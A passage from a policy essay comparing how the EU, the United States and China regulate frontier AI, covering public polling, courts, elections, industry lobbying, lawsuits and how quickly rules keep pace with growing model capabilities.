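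| Accuracy of output | Article 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Article 4: "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Assessment and filing | Article 6: every service for the public | Article 17: only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Article 7: the provider guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Article 7: "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
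| Users' identity | Article 9: users must give their real identity | No such article |
| Overuse | Article 10: protect all users from addiction | Article 10: protect minors |
| Profiling of users | Article 11: banned | Article 11: no ban, but limits on collecting and keeping personal data |
| Banned output | Article 15: retrain the model within three months so that it can't recur | Article 14: stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
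| Fines | Article 20: up to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: penalties under other laws |

Slaughter and May also point out that the final text lets providers pass some responsibility for compliance to users through a service agreement.

Most of these changes eased the requirements on companies. Some also reduced protection for users by removing the ban on profiling and the safeguard against addiction for adults. Companies still had to keep out subversive content, and now also had to report illegal content to the authorities. If ordinary users had been the main influence on the final text, the ban on profiling would probably have survived.

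The CAC didn't publish the comments or explain its changes, so outsiders can't trace any change to a particular person. Academics and people from technology companies openly criticised the draft, especially its demand for accuracy. The best-documented influence is the arrival of the state's economic planners, which Sheehan describes. The timing fits his account, since the CAC approved the measures on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. That was enough time to drop a few unworkable clauses but hardly enough to weigh many comments. However, the other six bodies may have obtained further changes before publication in July.

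In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese AI rules serve partly to signal support for the industry. If she is right, the softer text was meant for investors and local officials as much as for the people who had commented.

### What Europeans and Americans want

Large majorities want governments to control AI more firmly. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that in the EU's Eurobarometer survey of February and March 2026, 80% of Europeans thought AI should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers "face some constraints". Only 15% wanted "as few restrictions as possible", even at some risk to safety. The Eurobarometer normally interviews about 1,000 people in each member state, and about 500 in the smallest.

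This wording is fairly good because it mentions a drawback on each side. The 2025 survey was more leading. According to the Lisbon Council's *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies*, 83% thought it important for public authorities to shape AI and other digital technologies so that they respect "our rights and values", which few people would oppose. Neither survey described the AI Act or told people what drawbacks it would have for them.

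*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports results from a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States, conducted between 2024 and 2025. Majorities in all eleven countries supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, ranging from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

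In the same survey, demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when respondents considered a case where workers lost their jobs and firms made no extra profit. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This held for voters on the left and the right. None of the three sets of rules makes a frontier developer answer for the jobs its models replace, so even perfect enforcement would leave many voters dissatisfied.

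Europeans are also less certain about AI than the large majorities suggest. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports another survey of nine countries, in which between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. In continental Europe, 35% thought AI already harmed society, compared with 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons. People can want careful regulation without having made up their minds about AI, but a politician shouldn't treat the 80% as support for any particular rule.

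The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

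Among voters, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party, a gap well within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither. The chain of accountability assumes that voters can punish one party by electing another, which is difficult for voters who think both would handle AI badly.

### Why polls in China are hard to interpret

Surveys find much more enthusiasm for AI in China. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed about a thousand people online in China, and it warns that they are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The question wasn't about regulation, so the answers don't show whether Chinese people want stricter rules or think the CAC does its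 job well.

Surveying people in China directly about the CAC would be difficult. Foreign organisations must use a licensed Chinese firm for surveys and get official approval for those on social questions, which keeps many sensitive questions out. People may also hide their views from a stranger who asks about the government.

Researchers can measure this second problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the government. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one, but the researchers can't tell which individuals do. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that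 support for the party was around 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

People have less reason to lie about whether they like chatbots, so the enthusiasm for AI in China is probably largely real. Answers about the regulator deserve much less confidence, because they amount to answers about the party. Even an accurate poll would have less force in China than in Europe and America, partly because China has no opposition party that can use the results in an election.

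### Parliament, courts and complaints in the EU

The European Parliament can question the commissioner responsible for AI, hold hearings and set up inquiries. It shares control of the EU budget, so it has some influence on how many people the AI Office can hire. Two of its committees run a joint group that monitors how the Commission carries out the AI Act. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but that is too drastic a response to a dispute about one company's safety tests. A July 2025 motion to dismiss the Commission over other matters failed by 360 votes to 175.

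The Parliament can't order the AI Office to investigate a developer. In November 2026 two of its members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined civil society groups and researchers in an open letter to the EU's heads of government. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked for full enforcement of the rules, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

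The EU's courts protect developers better than they protect the public. A company can challenge a fine. Under a test the Court of Justice set in 1963, people can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them "directly and individually", which means it must single them out from everyone else. If the Commission accepted a weak promise from a developer and a hospital later suffered an attack, the hospital would struggle to overturn the Commission's decision because it affected every hospital in Europe in much the same way.

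Citizens have a better chance of getting documents. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for a *New York Times* journalist who had asked for text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it didn't have them, and the court found its explanation inadequate. People can request the AI Office's correspondence with a developer under the same access-to-documents law, though the Commission can refuse to release trade secrets. The European Ombudsman can investigate a refusal free of charge, but can only recommend a remedy.

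The AI Act created one body in which outsiders regularly meet the regulator, an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society. Uuk reports that the forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force. The members elected two chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office reported to them on its enforcement work. Having one commercial and one non-commercial chair gives civil society a firmer place than it had in the drafting of the Code. But the forum only advises the Commission, which also chooses its members.

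Individuals can complain about an AI system to a national authority. Only companies that build on a model have a formal right under the EU AI Act to complain about it to the AI Office. Citizens can send the Office information but have no right to a decision. Employees have been better protected since 2 August 2026, when EU whistleblower law began to cover breaches of the Act. An engineer in Paris who reports a hidden test result now has legal protection from dismissal, while one in San Francisco has to rely on California's law.

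### Congress and the midterm elections

Congress has stronger tools than the European Parliament. Its committees can force officials to testify and hand over documents, and Congress can change the law or cut an agency's funding. The majority party controls these powers. While Republicans ran both chambers, they had little interest in a public fight over Trump's unpublished framework for testing frontier models. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so they will chair the committees from January 2027. They could demand the framework and question the officials who restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. Passing a law will be harder, since Trump can veto it and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber.

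It is hard to say how much voters' views on AI affected the result. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters surveyed named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' win. Both can be true, because a voter worried about losing their job to AI might name the economy as the most important issue.

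Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These votes gave people no direct say over the models that companies train in the data centres. Blocking construction is a crude way to control a developer, because the company can build elsewhere, and moving won't make it test its models any better.

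### The industry's money in the elections

AI companies and their leaders tried to influence who was elected to the new Congress. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future and Public First were rival political networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit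 connected to Public First, on condition that the money wasn't spent on elections.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and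 that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates.

These results should reassure anyone who feared that the industry could buy control of Congress, but they don't show that its money had no influence. A politician who saw $8 million spent against someone who wrote a state AI law may decide to work on something else, and you couldn't see that decision in election results. Lobbying also continues after elections. MacCleery describes how more than 150 industry lobbyists reportedly worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination.

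Public First poses a subtler problem. It helps people who favour strict rules, but much of its money comes from a company that those rules would cover. If both sides of the debate over regulation depend on frontier developers for money, voters choose between two developers' ideas of regulation, and an independent campaign for jobs or against data centres has to compete with both.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

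On 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms, four non-profits asked a court, rather than Congress, to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

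The non-profits' case rests on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including their computer systems. As evidence, they cite attacks that AI models have carried out and warnings from the companies' leaders. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) adds that the non-profits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a claim that California's cities and counties have used against makers of lead paint.

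Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. This is a sensible argument, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

Winning an order this broad will be much harder. Most of the harm hasn't happened yet, and a judge may doubt that a court should decide whether development of an entire technology continues. The companies can also point to SB 53, in which California's legislature chose to let frontier development continue under certain conditions. The non-profits could answer that obeying one law doesn't excuse breaking another. Even if they won, the order would bind five companies but not Chinese developers.

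The case could do some good even if it fails. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. This comes close to what Bovens means by a forum, and it doesn't depend on whether the White House likes the company. But a complete halt ordered by one judge would be a strange form of democratic control, because San Francisco's voters don't elect their county's judges to settle this question for the whole world.

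State attorneys general have a stronger claim to speak for the public, since voters elect them in 43 states. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge hadn't ruled by mid-November. In October eight more states sued the company, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. The pause may have come from the Florida lawsuit, the incidents behind it or both, but OpenAI had to explain itself in public while the case was pending.

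### Suing and petitioning the state in China

Chinese citizens and companies can sue the government under the Administrative Litigation Law over a specific decision, such as a fine or a refusal to register a service, but they can't ask a court to strike down the Interim Measures. The law allows courts to review lower-ranking official documents in the course of a case, but expressly excludes departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. Citizens can suggest that the State Council review such a rule, and the State Council decides how to respond.

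A 2015 reform made it harder for Chinese courts to turn cases away, and the number of lawsuits against the government rose sharply. Plaintiffs still lose most of them. The CAC is particularly hard to challenge in court because it sits under the party's Central Committee, and it is unclear how far ordinary administrative law binds it. Courts are more willing to apply the Interim Measures against companies. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court used them in ordering an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

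People who don't want to sue can petition the government. Offices at every level accept complaints by letter or in person, and many now accept them online. The traditional system has a poor record. When the sociologist Yu Jianrong surveyed petitioners in Beijing in 2004, only about two in a thousand said petitioning had solved their problem.

Online complaints can be more effective. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments, and about a third responded. Counties were considerably more likely to respond when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no such difference. So officials respond to the public largely because they fear what their superiors will think. A complaint about a chatbot that leaks personal data could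 well succeed, but complaining to the CAC's superiors that it censors too much would not help, because they want the censorship.

The party's own supervision is the strongest check on the CAC. The party's disciplinary inspectors can detain officials. Lu Wei, who ran the CAC until 2016, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2019 for taking bribes worth 32 million yuan. The party also accused him of disloyalty to its leadership. His case gives his successors strong reasons to avoid corruption and to please Xi Jinping. It would not make them worry about having approved a dangerous model unless party leaders were worried about it too.

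### Whether the rules bypass voters

Some critics think Western regulators are hardly more democratic than the companies they regulate. In *The public has been shut out of the AI debate* (November 2023), Lewis called Biden's order "equivalent to a monarchical decree" and accused the Commission of trying to regulate AI without democratic controls. Earlier that year Thierry Breton, an unelected commissioner, had called himself "the enforcer" on a visit to Silicon Valley. Lewis also thought elites had fixed the agenda in advance. He believed a public consultation would have raised practical matters such as job losses, and he called talk of superintelligence an "implausible fantasy".

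Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey suggests that Lewis was right about jobs. The rest of his point about the agenda no longer holds up well, since eight in ten Americans now want the government to keep AI under human control. His description of the EU was already wrong when he wrote it, because the elected Parliament had voted on the Act five months earlier and was pushing for stricter duties than several governments wanted.

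Defenders of the rules can reply that democracies have to delegate. A parliament can't vote on every hacking test, any more than it votes on the dose of every medicine. It sets the aims and limits, and officials with more time and expertise work out the details. If the officials do this badly, voters can complain to the representatives who gave them the job. A frontier developer has no such mandate, so even a remote and unelected regulator has a better claim to decide than the company.

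This reply works only if the legislature has made the important choices, as both EU and US law recognise. The EU treaties require the legislature to settle the "essential elements" of a law itself. The US Supreme Court has held since 1928 that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

By that standard, the 2023 order is hard to defend as delegation, because Congress made no choice about AI when it passed the Defense Production Act. "Monarchical" is an exaggeration, since the president who stretched the act was elected, and voters could remove his party and did. But winning an election didn't give him a mandate from Congress. Trump's testing framework has the same weakness, and voters can't even read it.

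The AI Act does better, because the Parliament and the Council decided which developers have duties, what those duties are and how large the fines can be. But they did not decide how much risk a developer may impose on other people, which is arguably the most important choice. The Code's drafters, who met the developers in separate workshops, left that choice to the companies. The critics' charge is fair on this point, though it is false of the Act as a whole.

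Besides voting and responding to consultations, the public can have a say by challenging decisions after they are made. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to do this because a majority can overlook a minority's interests and whoever runs a consultation can leave awkward subjects off the agenda. They name three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and there must be sources of information that the powerful don't control. They apply these mainly to companies, but the conditions suit regulators just as well.

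Americans can organise, and they have courts and states willing to challenge the companies and the White House. They lack information, above all about the government's testing framework. Europeans have more published rules but can rarely get a court to hear them when the AI Office does too little. In China, the party limits people's ability to organise, get information and challenge decisions in court. The European gap would be the easiest to close. The EU already lets environmental groups ask it to reconsider decisions that may break environmental law, and take it to court if it refuses. The Parliament and the Council could give groups that represent patients, workers or consumers the same right against the AI Office.

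## Keeping the rules in step with the technology

Developers release new frontier models every few months, while laws and court cases often take years. A citizen who took the AI Office to court might win years after the developer had replaced the model in dispute. Whether democratic government is too slow for AI, as many people conclude, depends on which parts of a rule new technology makes outdated and how quickly someone can change them.

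### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, change is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming", a phrase quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that change is hard by then because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

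In 2020 a government could have made the few companies that trained large language models run almost any test, but its officials might well have asked about fake news and overlooked hacking. By June 2026 the US government knew to worry about hacking, but when it forced two Anthropic models offline, a customer that relied on them sued within eleven days.

Collingridge thought people make such decisions in ignorance, unable even to put odds on the outcomes. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve this, so he looked for ways to keep decisions easy to correct. For a lawmaker, that means writing rules that can be fixed soon after a mistake comes to light.

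The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others worry about a slightly different difficulty, the "pacing problem". Even when everyone can see what is wrong, legislatures get stuck, agencies take years to revise their regulations, and courts are slower still. Meanwhile the technology speeds up, leaving some of its problems under outdated rules and others under none.

People draw opposite lessons from this dilemma. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach wants "upstream" governance, meaning control over how companies develop a risky technology before it spreads. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay critical of early regulation, replies that Wallach is basically restating the dilemma. This is fair, because a lawmaker can want to act early without knowing what to require. But waiting doesn't escape the dilemma either, because lawmakers lose control over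 the technology as they learn more about it.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the idea that law is in a race with technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) treats the law's struggle to keep up as a metaphor. In the earlier *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complains that people who use this metaphor rarely define what keeping up would mean, and argues that most new technology creates no need for law to catch up. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Likewise, breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the code.

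According to *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), new technology can make an existing rule uncertain, too broad, too narrow or obsolete. The AI Act already has some of these faults. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Its compute threshold is too narrow when an efficient model falls below it, and will become too broad as ordinary models rise above it. The duty to report on each model before release could become obsolete if developers updated a single model every day instead of releasing separate ones.

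This list is more useful for drafting a rule than a count of days is, because an old rule may fit a new model well. But it doesn't fully answer Marchant's complaint, because someone still has to notice the fault and repair it, which takes time.

### How long the three rules took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The AI Office could not compel a model provider to do anything until 2 August 2026, more than five years later.

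| Stage of the AI Act | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the Parliament's position | 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 784 | 41% |
| Negotiation up to the provisional deal | 14 June to 9 December 2023 | 178 | 9% |
| Final text, votes and publication | 9 December 2023 to 1 August 2024 | 236 | 12% |
| Law in force, no duties yet for model providers | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 366 | 19% |
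| Duties for new models, no enforcement powers | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 365 | 19% |

Politicians needed about half of this time to reach a deal. Another 731 days passed after the Act came into force, because legislators gave companies and officials time to prepare. A grace period is sensible when a company has to build a testing team from nothing, but the second year is harder to justify, since companies had duties during that year and the Office could do little if they ignored them.

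The total also overstates how long Europe took to regulate frontier models, since the 2021 proposal contained no duties for them. The Parliament adopted a text with such duties in June 2023. The duties began 780 days after that vote, and enforcement began 1,145 days after it.

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, 126 days after the first draft came out on 11 April. The public had 29 days to comment, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the text 13 days after comments closed. It published the text 51 days later, on 13 July, which left companies 33 days to prepare.

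The US figure of 448 days is how long the 2023 order lasted, from Biden's signature to Trump's revocation, so it is not comparable with the other two figures, which measure drafting time. The order was the fastest of the three to reach developers, because it gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring reports.

The order may have come too early to matter much. Biden issued it while control was still easy, as Collingridge would have advised, but it was revoked before most of the models it was written for existed. The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the order's main threshold for training compute was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. xAI may well have had to report the model while the order was in force, because training begins long before release. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have exceeded the threshold by the start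 of 2027.

### What happened in the meantime

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it grew about 1.7-fold between the draft of China's Interim Measures and the date they took effect, sevenfold while the 2023 US order was in force, and almost 5,000-fold between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of enforcement.

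This growth may slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of it, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier developers will probably reach around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips, which would need more data centre capacity, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Officials who monitored construction would therefore get about two years' warning, roughly the time the AI Act gave model providers between its entry into force and the start of enforcement.

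METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete rather than the compute used to train it. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to the model's results to predict the model's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the model should succeed on half its attempts. Human time indicates how difficult a task is, and the model usually works much faster.

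METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released days after the EU duties began in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a month after enforcement began. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about seventeenfold in the thirteen months between the two releases.

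Specialists did not predict all of this progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and thought 40 hours was near the top of the likely range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra describes revising this forecast after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. A statute that incorporated the most optimistic expert forecast in January would have been outdated by the autumn.

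New models also come out faster than officials can study them. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months. GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks after the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, and 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that it came out two days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, and it sometimes skips one.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is a set of hard mathematics problems. The best score on its hardest group, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that month also solved the last problem no AI had solved. So AI went from failing nearly all of the Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in about the time that the AI Office had to wait for its powers.

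### How much weight these comparisons can bear

The FrontierMath result shows that officials' beliefs about what AI can't do can be proved wrong within a year. The higher score doesn't mean that models became twenty times more capable or dangerous, because scores can't rise above 100%, Epoch AI revised the problems between the two dates, and proving theorems is a different skill from breaking into networks.

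Task length is an imperfect measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The seventeenfold rise therefore doesn't mean that ability rose seventeenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons.

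Most of METR's older tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to calculate the length of real work that models could handle at an 80% success rate. The results were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. AI that excels at checkable tasks but is poor at choosing what to do next would replace fewer workers than the chart suggests, though it could still be very good at hacking, where success is easy to check.

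Fast progress makes the tests used to enforce a rule outdated much sooner than the duty to test. The AI Act's duty to test the most capable models made as much sense for GPT-5 as it does for GPT-6 Astra. But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. By November it had added longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are mostly estimates. The 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as also "getting harder to measure". A regulator could easily end up enforcing a well-drafted duty with outdated tests.

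The pace could increase again if AI does more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a one-year grace period covers what used to be two years of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the report's main conclusions to avoid helping other developers. The commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions leave lawmakers without the best available evidence on how fast AI is advancing when they have to decide how fast to act.

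### Ways to update a rule

Governments rarely have to start again from nothing. These are the main changes since the three sets of rules appeared, with the original rules and a California statute for comparison:

| Rule or change | First public text | In effect | Time | Vote in an elected legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | November 2024 | July 2025 | 8 months | No |
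| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months | No |
| AI Omnibus | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| US reporting regulation | September 2024 | Never | | No |
| Trump's order on testing frontier models | None | June 2026 | | No |
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | No |
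| China's labelling rules | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months | No |
| China's AI ethics review | August 2025 | March 2026 | 7 months | No |
| China's rules on AI companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months | No |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | September 2022 | January 2026 | 40 months | Passed by a legislature without competitive elections |

In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that fills in or adjusts details of a law. The Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object, and they can give themselves another three. The whole procedure could be finished within a year. But a quick procedure doesn't guarantee quick updates. The official text of July 2026 still contained the original threshold, two years after the Act came into force. On Epoch AI's trend, training compute had grown 25-fold in that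 time. The Commission may have good reasons to leave the threshold alone, since raising it would release some developers from their duties.

Guidelines are quicker still because the Commission can issue them alone. It consulted the public on its guidelines for general-purpose models for about a month and published them two weeks before the duties began. The Code of Practice took longer, but it can include detail that soon goes out of date, such as when to repeat a test.

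Technical standards are the slowest part of the EU system. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The US president can replace a policy in a day, and Trump signed at least four orders on AI between January 2025 and September 2026. The June 2026 order also lets officials, without the president's signature, change the test scores at which a model comes under review. The rule can therefore follow the technology closely, but the public can't see those scores.

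Biden's order also had an updating clause, which told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies must report and to revise the definition regularly. The department kept the order's provisional thresholds for all 448 days the order was in force, and it took more than ten months to propose the regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but the technical work it requires can take as long as it does under a statute.

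### China's rule-by-rule approach

The CAC has added narrower rules around the Interim Measures instead of rewriting them. The labelling rules require services to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. They took effect on the same day as a compulsory technical standard that sets out how to do this. The EU failed to make its rules and standards for high-risk AI take effect together.

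The July 2026 rules cover companion services, chatbots that imitate a human personality and keep people company. When the CAC wrote the Interim Measures, regulators were mostly concerned with what a chatbot might say. By late 2025 they were also worried about users becoming emotionally dependent on one. The new rules took effect seven months after the draft and left the filing system for chatbots unchanged. Collingridge would probably have liked this approach, because a mistake in one narrow rule is fairly easy to correct.

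The Cybersecurity Law is a statute, so the CAC couldn't amend it alone. Amendments first drafted in September 2022 took effect on 1 January 2026. That is about as long as the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, even though no opposition party in China can hold up a bill. The clause on AI was added only in the last weeks of drafting. It supports research and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring, but gives frontier developers few specific duties. China's speed therefore seems to come more from its use of departmental rules than from one-party government itself. One-party government does make it easier to rely on such rules, since voters can't punish the Party for bypassing the legislature.

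Chinese regulators have kept up well with how people use chatbots but, judging by the published rules, less well with what the most capable models can do. Labels help people tell real photographs from generated ones, and the rules on AI companions may protect lonely teenagers, but neither deals with a model that can break into a hospital's network. The ethics review comes closer, but it mostly relies on the developer's own committee. The state's AI safety framework, which officials have updated every September since 2024, covers more of the dangers of frontier models, but it only makes recommendations.

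### The AI Omnibus

The EU's fastest change to the AI Act was a delay to some of its duties. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applications, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus (also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI) delayed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

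According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the reason was that the standards, the procedures for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready. Without standards, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a fine if an official disagreed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the legislators signed the text on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the old deadline.

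Because of the delay, a person whom a badly tested system rejects for a job in spring 2027 will have none of the protection originally scheduled for that year. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start probably exempts more systems. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained less from the Omnibus than companies that had waited. Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the duties will cover, and those companies can benefit when a standard is unfinished.

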